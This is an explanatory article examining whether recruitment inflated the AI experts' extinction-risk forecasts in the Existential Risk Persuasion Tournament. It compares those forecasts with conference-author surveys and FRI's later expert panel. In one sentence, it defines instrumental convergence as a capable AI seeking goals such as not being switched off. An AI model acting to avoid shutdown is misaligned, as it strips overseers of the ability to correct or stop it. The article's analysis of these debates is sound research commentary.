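# Selection bias among the AI-risk experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

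## The tournament and how its experts were recruited

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a study in which two groups of people estimated how likely humanity is to suffer a catastrophe, or to die out, by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an organisation that does research on forecasting methods, ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023 in a report of some 750 pages, *Forecasting Existential Risks*. One group consisted of 89 superforecasters: generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. The other consisted of 80 experts on artificial intelligence, biological risk, nuclear weapons, climate change or long-run risk in general. (Some of FRI's own posts swap the two numbers. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts,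 but the report's breakdown of the experts by field adds up to 80.)

The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Other researchers have built on the tournament's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), for example, uses them as its gold standard for the future risk of biological catastrophes, while acknowledging that they may be wrong. Whether the 3% represents the opinion of AI experts in general, as a reader who sees it out of context will naturally assume, depends on who these experts were and how they came to be in the study.

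### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 59 questions. Every participant had to answer the central ones, about the chance that AI, nuclear war and other dangers would cause a catastrophe or extinction by 2030, 2050 or 2100. Each person also received a random selection from a pool of 45 shorter-range questions, about topics such as the cost of the largest AI training run.

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone. FRI then put superforecasters and experts into separate teams, with experts from all the fields mixed together, to discuss and revise their forecasts. Next it merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again. In the last stage, each team looked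 at the other teams' forecasts and could change its own in response. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their reasons during the tournament.

Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for accuracy until then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already argued that standard forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For the long-range questions, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would answer, and FRI rewarded those who came closest. The idea is that people trying to guess a well-informed group's judgment will reason in much the same way as people trying to guess the truth. However, the headline medians come from a separate question, in which participants gave their own beliefs and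 FRI did not reward their answers.

FRI counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years as a catastrophe. The medians for 2100 were these:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% (AI experts) | 2.13% |
| Nuclear weapons cause extinction | 0.5% (nuclear experts) | 0.07% |
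| Natural events cause extinction | 0.004% | about the same |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The AI experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was almost eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for catastrophe was between five and six times as high. Karger had thought experts might simply be more worried about everything. He took the two groups' agreement on natural events such as asteroids, where both could start from a known historical rate, as evidence against that.

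Neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament. Recruitment therefore matters more than it would have if the discussion had pulled people towards a common answer, because each group's final views stayed close to those its members brought with them.

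### Selection bias and self-selection

Selection bias is an error in an estimate about a population that occurs because the people sampled differ systematically from that population. Self-selection bias is the kind caused by people's own choices about whether to apply, take part, or stay to the end.

An invented example shows how much selection bias can shift a median. Suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers, of whom 900 put the risk of extinction at 0.5% and 100 put it at 10%. The median is 0.5%. Suppose that half of the worried researchers sign up for a study of extinction risk, but only one in twenty of the others do. The study gets 50 worried people and 45 unworried ones, so its median is 10%, even though every participant is a real AI researcher who answered honestly. The error comes from the link between researchers' opinions and their chances of ending up in the sample, not from low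 participation alone. If one in twenty of each group had signed up, the median would have stayed at 0.5%.

In the XPT, such a link could have formed when FRI sent invitations, when people decided whether to apply, when FRI chose among applicants, or when participants dropped out.

### Outreach

FRI contacted organisations working on existential risk, relevant academic departments, and research labs at major universities and in companies. It also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the team asked people in its professional networks to forward the invitation to experts they knew.

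One advertisement appeared on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism (EA) community, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and in which concern about AI risk is common. The team sought people who "have studied existential risk topics, formally or informally", and encouraged anyone unsure of qualifying to apply anyway. Participants would have to commit at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and would receive between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on how engaged and accurate they were. The sign-up form included questions about applicants' views on existential risk. Ten respondents would win $2,000 each, with better odds for those who forecast well on some of the questions.

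The notice carried three endorsements. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the EA movement, called taking part "a very high-impact activity". Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, said his organisation had not paid for the tournament, but he found it exciting and expected to fund later forecasting work on existential risk. The third came from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research led to the term "superforecaster" and whose team was running the project. The team listed impact first among the reasons to join, saying the tournament would improve society's understanding of topics that could affect many generations.

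All this is a sensible way to find people who know the arguments about existential risk. It is a poor way to find a cross-section of AI researchers. Someone who builds language models and has never given extinction a thought does not fit the description of the person wanted, and someone who has thought about it and finds it silly has little reason to care about the impact on offer. That leaves the money. The minimum commitment comes to between 36 and 48 hours, so the lowest payment works out at roughly $40 to $55 an hour, which is probably not much of a draw for a senior researcher at a company lab. (The top payment is another matter, at $200 an hour or more, but nobody could count on it.)

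The EA Forum was one channel among several, and an invitation to a university department may have attracted quite different people. But FRI itself expected its recruitment channels to have had an effect. When Bridget Williams and FRI published the results on biological risk, a reader asked in the comments whether recruitment might have favoured the more worried biorisk experts. The team replied that several of its channels were close to the EA community or directly concerned with existential risk, so it presumed that its biorisk experts were more concerned about catastrophe than, say, attendees of the Global Health Security Conference. FRI gave no data for this expectation, and its answer was only about biorisk experts. However, the channels it named were the EA Forum and organisations working on existential risk, which are not specific to biologists.

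### Applications and screening

Karger said 500 people expressed interest, which would mean that about one in six got a place. He called the result "in many ways a convenience sample", meaning that it was made up of people who were within reach and willing to spend four months forecasting existential risks. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) did not claim to have a random set of experts from the United States or anywhere else. FRI also stated in Appendix 1 of the report that those who signed up "cannot be claimed to be" representative of the experts in each field, a passage that a reader quoted beneath FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023).

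Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publications and work history. When they disagreed, a third person decided after a group discussion. FRI then offered places to those with the most expertise.

Screening of this sort can keep out people who know nothing about the subject, but it can't correct a skewed pool of applicants, because it is based on what people have done rather than what they believe. If worried researchers were overrepresented among the 500, they would also have been overrepresented among the final 80, even if the screening was perfectly fair. The screening might even have increased their share, because in a tournament about existential risk, papers on existential risk from AI look like excellent evidence of expertise, and the people who write them rarely think the risk is negligible. How far this happened depends on how the analysts weighed such papers against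 ordinary work in machine learning.

Some participants had the impression that the screening was loose, according to anecdotes they posted under pseudonyms in online discussions of the results. One wrote that they got in despite not being an academic, a superforecaster, or "in any way involved or qualified", and that they withdrew during the team stage. Another, who was not a superforecaster, believed that FRI had counted them as one. A third reported seeing answers that made no sense, such as a higher probability for an event by 2030 than by 2050, and a forecaster who expected fewer than 100 more human beings ever to live.

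These stories are hard to interpret. Team members mostly knew each other by anonymous usernames, so a participant who saw a foolish answer in a mixed team could not always tell which group it came from. If a few unqualified people were included among the experts, they would not necessarily have raised the AI median. The person who withdrew was sceptical about existential risk and thought the long list of questions about extinction read a bit like an attempt to make people worry about it.

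FRI recruited the superforecasters by a different route, together with Good Judgment Inc., a company that runs forecasting tournaments. They had either earned the label in a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues or had finished among the top performers in the company's later tournaments. They too chose to take part, so self-selection is possible among them as well. But they qualified through their scores on questions that had nothing to do with existential risk, and an interest in the subject was no condition of entry. Those scores came from questions that resolve within about two years, which says little about how well anyone can forecast 2100. (On the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025 the two groups did about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.)

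### The 80 experts

The final group had 32 AI experts, 15 "general" experts who studied long-run risks to humanity, 12 biorisk experts, 12 nuclear experts and 9 climate experts. AI experts were the most numerous because FRI wanted the mix of experts to roughly match the mix of questions, and AI had the most questions.

The tournament counted a wide range of people as experts. FRI mentioned well-published AI researchers from top-ranked industrial and academic labs, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and existential-risk researchers at think tanks. It keeps participants' institutions and roles confidential, so outsiders cannot check how many of the 32 AI experts worked on building AI systems and how many on the dangers of AI. Williams did break down the biorisk group, in which she counted 14 experts where the report has 12. It had eight graduate students, four policy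 researchers, two medical doctors, one professor and two people in other advisory or strategic jobs, with some people holding more than one role. Such a panel is reasonable, but it is probably not what most readers picture when they see the word "experts".

FRI also asked participants about their ties to the EA community and their work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts said they had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. FRI itself said the sample "drew heavily" from the EA community.

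The 42% who had been to a meetup is a share of all 80 experts, though people often quote it when discussing the AI median. FRI's description of the sample gives no separate figure for the 32 AI experts. If all 80 answered the question, about 34 had been to a meetup. Because 48 of the experts worked in other fields, those 34 could include anywhere from none to all 32 of the AI experts, though neither extreme is believable. A share at or above the average seems the better guess for the AI experts, given how much attention the EA community pays to AI, but the 15 generalists who study existential risk for a living may account for a good part of the total.

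Meetup attendance is also a crude measure, because some people go once out of curiosity while others read the movement's literature for years without going to anything. The question about hours is more relevant because it concerns what people work on, but it also covers all the fields at once. More than half of the experts fell short of 200 hours a year, or about four hours a week, so most were not full-time professionals in existential risk.

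With only 32 AI experts, a modest change in who took part could have moved the median, which is midway between the 16th and 17th forecasts when all 32 are ranked from lowest to highest. Replacing four experts from the upper half with four others whose forecasts ranked at the bottom would lower the median to midway between the forecasts originally ranked 12th and 13th. The size of that drop depends on how tightly the forecasts clustered around 3%.

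### Dropout

About 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters left before the end, according to figures from the report that a reader cited beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. That left roughly 39 experts and 72 superforecasters. Participants who commented there described the tournament as a slog. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, and often waited more than a week for teammates to respond, by which time they had forgotten many of the details. Another kept going because they had made a commitment, because of the money, and because they strongly shared the motives for doing more forecasting of this kind, which suggests self-selection in at least this one case.

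Some evidence suggests that the participants who stayed to the end were, if anything, slightly less worried about AI than those who left. Attrition on this scale would be a serious concern if the experts who stayed were the ones most convinced of the danger. After the tournament, FRI sent participants a closing survey, and Hadshar reported the tournament forecasts of those who answered it. The 21 AI experts who answered had a median forecast of 2% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for all the AI experts. The superforecasters who answered had a median of 0.225%, against 0.38% for the full group. The headline 3% also includes forecasts from AI experts who did not answer the survey, so it does not depend only on those who stayed.

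This evidence is weak. Answering a closing survey is not quite the same as taking part in every stage, and with 21 people, the gap between 2% and 3% could reflect one or two individuals' answers and rounding to whole numbers. Still, the evidence makes dropout a less likely source of upward bias in the AI median than the outreach and the applications.

Karger reached a similar assessment from different evidence. He thought the dropout was "a big problem" for measuring how far people changed their minds, because many more experts than superforecasters had left. He was not too worried about the overall medians, since those who stayed had barely moved from their initial forecasts, and he thought those who left would not have moved much either. FRI still changed its methods for its next study, on nuclear risk, giving about 100 experts a survey instead of asking them for four months of online discussion.

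## The argument that recruitment raised the experts' estimates

The argument that selection bias raised the experts' figures appeared in the EA Forum comments on FRI's AI results. A reader noted that many more of the experts than of the superforecasters had been to an EA meetup, and thought this had probably shifted the experts' answers. The reader expected that the median would have been lower if every AI expert had answered, reasoning that people who worry about AI are more likely to answer questions about it. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader version of the argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They suggest that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that their colleagues then reinforce the belief. That would affect any sample of AI researchers, however a study recruited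 them.

The argument about the XPT has four premises:

1. The XPT's AI experts included a larger share of people from the AI-risk community (those in and around EA who work on the danger or worry about it) than AI experts in general do.
2. People from that community give higher estimates of AI extinction risk than other AI experts.
3. No selection in the opposite direction cancels the effect.
4. The effect is large enough to explain much of the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

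The last premise matters for the claim that recruitment explains why the experts and superforecasters disagreed, but it isn't needed for the narrower claim that 3% is too high as a measure of AI experts' opinion.

The argument's premise, that the community made up a larger share of the 32 AI experts than of AI researchers at large, is hard to dispute. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI's way of finding experts was "somewhat ad hoc", and that the experts had closer ties to EA, and were perhaps younger, than people would expect. Karger would have preferred to sample from a defined list of, say, 2,000 people.

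None of this shows that the experts are wrong. Suppose a town holds a meeting about whether its dam is safe, and only the residents who have inspected the dam attend. Their median opinion would not reliably reflect what the town believes, but it might still be accurate about the dam. Similarly, the XPT's AI experts could be unrepresentative of their profession and either closer to the truth than the rest of it or further away. Karger warned against assuming that the true figure lies between the experts' and the superforecasters' answers.

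### Whether concern or study comes first

People in the AI-risk community do worry more about AI than other experts do. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. They rated the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge, but the difference is large.

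The AI safety community may give higher estimates because people who are already worried join it, or because people become worried by studying the arguments. In the second case, the higher estimates partly reflect what its members have learned. Field leans towards this second explanation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas, and 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that a capable AI would seek some of the same things, such as not being switched off, to achieve almost any final goal. But worried people also have more reason to read about the subject, so a survey taken at one point in time can't separate the two explanations.

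Someone who spends a few months on the arguments for AI risk and finds them weak will probably leave the field or never join it, so a survey of safety researchers will miss that person. A field could therefore consist almost entirely of worried people even if its arguments convinced only a minority of those who examined them carefully.

The XPT provides a little evidence that hearing the experts' arguments is not enough to make people worry. The superforecasters had months of access to those arguments, and the experts had a financial incentive to be persuasive. Yet the superforecasters' median estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, according to the figures Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris. The AI experts' median also fell, from 6% to 3%, which is a larger change than the tournament's general lack of persuasion would suggest. Karger thought persuasion or the news at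 the time could explain the experts' drop, but was wary of drawing strong conclusions from it.

This is weak evidence against the learning explanation, because the participants divided their attention among 59 questions. One superforecaster who took part thought the discussion should have focused on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Years of study could well have an effect even though a few months of comment threads had none.

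Which explanation is right does not affect how well the sample represents AI experts in general, because too many well-informed people distort a sample just as too many anxious people do. But it matters when deciding how much weight to give the 3% estimate.

### Selection in the other direction

Karger suggested that the AI experts may have been less worried than those who did not take part. The most worried people may have skipped the forecasting exercise, which took about 50 hours, because they wanted to spend that time reducing the risk.

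This may well have happened, but it probably didn't cancel out the community's over-representation. If one AI researcher in twenty belongs to the community, a representative sample of 32 would include one or two members. Losing them would barely change the median, while adding a dozen could change it a lot. Busyness could have had a larger effect if the community members who found time for the tournament were less worried than the rest. There is some evidence that the experts as a whole were less worried than the community's core. At an EA summit for people working on existential risk, the 59 attendees who answered a survey gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction by 2100, compared with 6% for the XPT's experts.

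Karger was not very concerned about missing the most worried experts, because the XPT's figures were so similar to those from earlier studies of expert opinion. However, an EA Forum reader guessed that the figures matched because similar people had answered both times. If so, the match shows that people of that sort give consistent estimates, but it is weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

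Selection may also have affected the superforecasters. Three told Karger they did not want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. The superforecasters who did join may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the same of the forecasting community as a whole, because it overlaps with EA. Three people can't have made much difference, because adding three very low forecasts to a group of 89 moves the median down by only one and a half places in the ranking. If many others declined for the same reason without saying so, the true gap between experts and superforecasters is wider than the one FRI measured, but this doesn't affect whether 3% is representative of AI experts.

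AI researchers are a selected group too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of people who attended a talk at Harvard, mentions career selection as something that could lower AI researchers' estimates. Presumably, people who expect AI to end in disaster are less inclined to make a career of building it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite effect, and both effects may be real. A perfectly representative sample of AI researchers would show what AI researchers think, but it would still reflect who chooses to enter the field.

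Another possible bias is that the experts who agreed to take part were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, such as the idea that AI could wipe out humanity this century. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that joining a long forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but strange for an expert with a demanding job. The reader took the experts' high dropout rate as a sign that many had second thoughts about joining. To test for this bias, the reader proposed giving participants a personality questionnaire and recruiting a comparison group of equally busy academics from unrelated fields. If the reader is right, even the experts with no ties to EA may have given higher estimates than their colleagues would have.

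### How far recruitment could move the median

An invented example gives a sense of the possible size of the effect. Suppose members of the AI-risk community have a median estimate of 10% and other AI experts have a median of 1%. Suppose also that each group's estimates are log-normal, meaning that they form a bell curve on a scale where each step is a factor of ten, and that the standard deviation is one such step. About two-thirds of the non-members then fall between 0.1% and 10%. (A curve this wide puts about one member in six above 100%, which is impossible, but cutting those estimates down to 100% would leave the medians unchanged.)

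The sample's median is about 1.1% if community members make up 5% of it and about 2.6% if they make up 42%. This over-representation multiplies the median by about 2.4, while the median among the XPT's AI experts was almost eight times the superforecasters'. On a logarithmic scale, recruitment would therefore explain about two-fifths of the gap. The community's share of the AI experts may have been higher than 42%. If it was 70%, the median would be about 5.2%, and recruitment would explain about three-quarters of the gap.

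Explaining the whole gap between the experts and the superforecasters is much harder under these assumptions. Suppose the non-members agree with the superforecasters and have a median of 0.38%. For a sample with 42% members to reach a median of 3%, the members' median would have to be about 98%.

The result depends heavily on how much the two groups' estimates overlap. In the most extreme case, every member gives a higher estimate than every non-member. The non-members then occupy the bottom 58% of the ranking, and the median of the whole sample falls at their 86th percentile (0.50 divided by 0.58). About one non-member in seven therefore still gives an estimate at or above the sample median, however high the members' estimates are.

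This limits how far the median can move up the ranking of non-members, but the estimate itself can still rise a lot, because the 86th percentile of a group that disagrees widely can be many times its median. In the invented example it would be about 12 times the median. The AI experts' actual forecasts were spread even more widely. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a quarter of them were at or below 0.25% and a quarter were at or above 12%. If every member had given a higher forecast than every non-member, the non-members' median would have been at the 29th percentile of the whole group, which is somewhere between 0.25% and 3% and probably near the bottom of that range. That could be very close to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

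Recruitment could therefore explain the entire gap, but only if hardly any community member were less worried than any outsider, which is hard to believe given how much these people disagree about AI. It more likely raised the median by a factor of two to five, which would put the median for AI experts in general between 0.6% and 1.5%. That range depends on invented distributions and is only a rough guide. A table of the AI experts' forecasts split by meetup attendance would be more informative than all of these calculations.

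### Comparisons within the tournament

The nuclear results are evidence against the view that EA recruitment caused the gap. The nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear war was 7.4 times the superforecasters' (0.55% against 0.074%, before rounding), close to the ratio of 7.9 for AI. Yet prominent EA writers don't regard nuclear war as an especially likely cause of extinction. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next hundred years at 0.1%, a figure that covers other permanent disasters as well as extinction. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement found the nuclear experts' figure surprising for this reason. If EA opinion had influenced the nuclear experts, it should have lowered their estimates.

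There were only 12 nuclear experts, so their median is imprecise. The comparison also doesn't rule out a more general kind of selection, since nuclear specialists who volunteer for a tournament about existential risk may worry about nuclear war more than their colleagues do, whatever they think of EA. Still, the nuclear figures suggest that experts' estimates can be seven or eight times as high as superforecasters' even without the AI-risk community's influence.

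A general tendency to expect the worst would fit the tournament's finding that participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Karger thought this pattern might reflect a belief about how fragile or resilient the world is, but said FRI could not distinguish that from plain optimism and pessimism. Participants might also have expected advanced AI to make biological or nuclear disasters more likely, which would link the estimates even if temperament played no role. Experts and superforecasters agreed on natural extinction risks, but this is only weak evidence against such a tendency, because temperament has little effect on estimates when people can start from a historical rate.

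The two groups also disagreed about questions other than risk. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The AI experts evidently expected AI to transform the world, for better or worse. That belief is common in the AI-risk community, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about why people go into AI research, it should be common among other AI researchers too.

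The AI experts disagreed more about AI extinction risk than the 15 general experts on existential risk did. The general experts' estimates were mostly within a factor of 10 to 100 of each other, with no real outliers. Most of the AI experts' estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, and two were far lower. If FRI had drawn the AI experts entirely from one like-minded community, their estimates should have been closer together, as the general experts' were.

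Participants with high reciprocal scores, meaning they were good at predicting other people's forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts by reciprocal score gave a median estimate of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts. For extinction by 2050, their median was 0.08%, compared with 1.1% for all AI experts. The better forecasters among the experts may have been less worried, which would be a reason to trust the lower estimates.

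A less interesting explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. Participants had to predict the superforecasters' answers as well as the experts', so someone who thought the risk was 40% and guessed that others agreed would have missed both targets badly, while someone at 1% would have come fairly close to both. A moderate or low estimate would then go with a high score even if it had no connection with forecasting skill. The group is also small, since a fifth of 32 people is only about six.

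Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other participants' long-range forecasts of it. The proponents' own long-range forecasts were also particularly extreme, though their short-range ones were not. The journal article attributes this to people looking for evidence that confirms their views, which is easier when no embarrassing result is likely soon. One would also expect the overestimation from people who spend much of their time with others who share their concern. This makes the proponents' forecasts look less reliable, but it doesn't show how many strong proponents FRI recruited.

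### Anchoring on earlier forecasts

The experts' estimates may instead reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The background material on AI that FRI gave participants listed seven earlier forecasts and survey results. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The EA Forum reader who made the selection argument suspected that the AI experts had been reluctant to stray far from these numbers, most of which came from EA sources, and that the superforecasters were better at resisting them. If so, a representative group of AI experts might also have estimated around 3%.

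FRI's survey of the public shows how strong such effects can be. Several hundred people recruited online gave a median of 2% for AI extinction risk by 2100. FRI then showed them the probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, and their median fell to one in 30 million. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when FRI removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have had no particular number in mind and only wanted to say that extinction was very unlikely.

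An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the effect was probably weaker in the tournament itself, because most of the experts already had well-thought-out views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The reader who raised the issue replied that an effect of six orders of magnitude could shrink a lot and still matter.

Anchoring explains the gap only if the experts were much more susceptible to it, because both groups had access to the same material. The experts' answers don't look tightly anchored either, since half of them were below 0.25% or above 12%. The listed forecasts could also have lowered some estimates. One participant, who put AI extinction risk at 22%, thought many others had treated Ord's estimate of 10% as the most pessimistic respectable opinion and had not wanted to go above it. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, FRI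 had not yet tried the list of unlikely events on experts or superforecasters.

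## Estimates from AI experts recruited in other ways

If the XPT's recruitment raised its median, AI experts recruited in other ways should give lower estimates. The evidence is mixed. Surveys of machine-learning researchers produced medians at least as high as the XPT's, but a larger expert panel that FRI set up three years later produced lower ones.

### Surveys of conference authors

In the summer of 2022, while the XPT was under way, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, emailed about 4,300 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. About 17% (738 people) replied. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species, and the median answer was 5%.

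Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in the autumn of 2023 and published it in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to authors from six venues instead of two, and 2,778 people replied, or about 15%. The median was again 5%, and it was also 5% among authors whose version of the question specified the next 100 years. (People sometimes compare the XPT's 3% with a figure of 16.2% from this survey, but that is a mean, which a minority of very high answers can pull up.)

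These surveys avoid the XPT's outreach problem because they draw their samples from lists of people who have published a paper on any topic in machine learning. To be listed, a researcher doesn't have to read the EA Forum, know someone at FRI, or set aside several months to think about extinction.

However, about five in six authors did not reply, and earlier surveys give some reason to suspect that those who did were more worried. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, whose work on FRI's panel is described below, note that in a 2014 poll by Müller and Bostrom, people working on theoretical AI were more likely to respond and more likely to be concerned about AI's effects. In an AI Impacts survey published in 2018, respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than non-respondents, and these differences were associated with more optimistic views about when human-level AI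 would arrive. Neither finding shows how much non-response changed the estimates of extinction risk.

By a rough calculation, non-response could have raised the 5% median, but it probably didn't turn a negligible figure into a substantial one. According to Field's summary, about 40% of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. If these worried authors were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up 25% of all authors, and the true median would be at the respondents' 40th percentile instead of their 50th. Even if every worried author had replied, the true median would be at about the 32nd percentile. Both figures assume that, among the less worried authors, opinion had no effect on who replied.

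The wording of the question is a bigger obstacle to comparing the 5% with the XPT's 3%. AI Impacts' question included permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, so the same authors should have given a lower figure for extinction alone. It is hard to guess how much lower, because answers to such questions are not very consistent. Grace and colleagues asked another group of authors about the same outcome, but only if it resulted from humans' inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than the wider one that includes it, so the difference must come from how people reacted to the wording or from chance differences between the groups.

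The surveys therefore can't show whether the XPT's experts were more or less worried than conference authors. But they make it unlikely that only people recruited through EA channels give estimates of a few percent.

Field's survey also relied mainly on NeurIPS authors. Field emailed 1,090 people, including about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship, and 10% replied. About two-thirds of them were academics. Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety tended to be more concerned, so a sample that favours people who know the arguments, as the XPT's did, would probably give higher estimates than one that doesn't.

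Still, the other researchers tended to agree that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with average agreement of 3.95 out of 5 among academics and 3.71 among people in industry. Both groups also leaned towards the view that people overstate those risks. These ratings don't translate into a probability, because someone could consistently hold both opinions whether they put the risk at 1% or 5%.

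### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025, FRI has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how FRI recruited the experts and reports their answers from the first three rounds.

FRI drew up lists of the people whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult about AI, and then invited them:

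- **Computer scientists:** the most-cited authors in AI, including a separate group of younger ones, and authors of the papers that reviewers rated highest at NeurIPS and another large conference, ICLR.
- **Economists:** highly cited authors on technology and growth, and members of a standing panel of prominent US economists.
- **Industry professionals:** contributors to frontier models and employees of well-funded AI companies.
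- **Policy professionals:** research staff at institutions that lead the debate on AI.

FRI also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI and let invitees recommend others who met its criteria.

LEAP also requires much less work from its members than the XPT did. Each survey has five or six questions and takes about 30 to 40 minutes, and FRI pays experts $2,000 for a year. Most of the questions are about topics such as electricity use, drug discovery and the share of working hours in which people use AI. An economist who thinks talk of extinction is silly could still find the panel worthwhile, but would have had much less reason to join a four-month tournament about existential risk.

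By the end of the third wave, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry and 68 economists. More than half were economists or policy specialists, so the panel's median doesn't quite reflect the opinion of people who build AI. The policy group included people from the Brookings Institution and RAND, and from organisations with a strong interest in AI risk, such as the Future of Life Institute.

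The response rate was even lower than in AI Impacts' surveys. FRI's lists eventually contained 4,013 people, of whom 280 (7%) completed a survey. Among people in industry, the rate was 3.5%. The panel's other members seem to have come mostly through recommendations.

Unlike the XPT, LEAP provides a direct measure of self-selection by people close to EA. They made up 14% of the people FRI invited but 28% of those who responded, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else. FRI defined closeness to EA broadly, counting funding ties, public endorsement, self-identification, and any work focused on AI safety or existential risk. It probably knew more about the people who enrolled than about those who ignored the invitation, so the true difference may be smaller. But even among people invited by name to a general survey about AI, those with EA ties seem to have been much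 keener to take part.

If 5% of the authors invited to the conference surveys belonged to the AI-risk community, and they too were 2.4 times as likely to reply as other authors, they would make up about 11% of respondents. With the invented distributions used earlier for the XPT, that would raise the median from about 1.1% to 1.3%. Community membership alone would therefore have had little effect on AI Impacts' 5%, though worried authors outside the community may also have been more likely to reply.

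FRI corrected for the difference by giving less weight to answers from overrepresented groups, so that the panel roughly matched the original invitees in age, experience, EA ties and several other characteristics. This lowered the weighted share of people with EA ties to 12%. Murphy and colleagues report that the correction did not meaningfully change the results.

That is reassuring about the first three waves, which covered AI's progress, its use in science, and its adoption and social effects, but less so about catastrophe, where people with EA ties are likely to differ most from everyone else. Weighting also can't correct for characteristics that FRI didn't record. For example, if worried economists with no EA ties were more likely to join than less worried ones, the weighted panel would still be too worried.

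FRI claims only that the weighted panel represents the people on its initial lists in the characteristics used for weighting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists selection bias among the limitations of expert surveys and credits LEAP with addressing some of these limitations by questioning the same people repeatedly. Repeated questioning helps show how individuals change their minds, but it can't correct for the absence of people who never joined.

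### LEAP's estimates of AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the panel about catastrophic risk in the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It defined an AI catastrophe much as the XPT did, as AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' medians, and Hadshar gives the XPT's medians for the same dates.

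| AI catastrophe by | XPT AI experts, 2022 | LEAP experts, 2026 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 5% | 2% | 0.73% |
| 2100 | 12% | 5% | 2.13% |

For 2050 and 2100, the XPT's experts gave estimates about two and a half times as high as LEAP's. On a logarithmic scale, LEAP's figures are roughly halfway between those of the XPT's two groups.

The similar figures for 2030 are misleading because the XPT's experts were forecasting over about eight years and LEAP's over about four and a half. The risk per year was about one and a half times as high in the LEAP experts' forecasts. The difference in length matters much less for the later dates, because the four years between the forecasts are a small part of the whole period.

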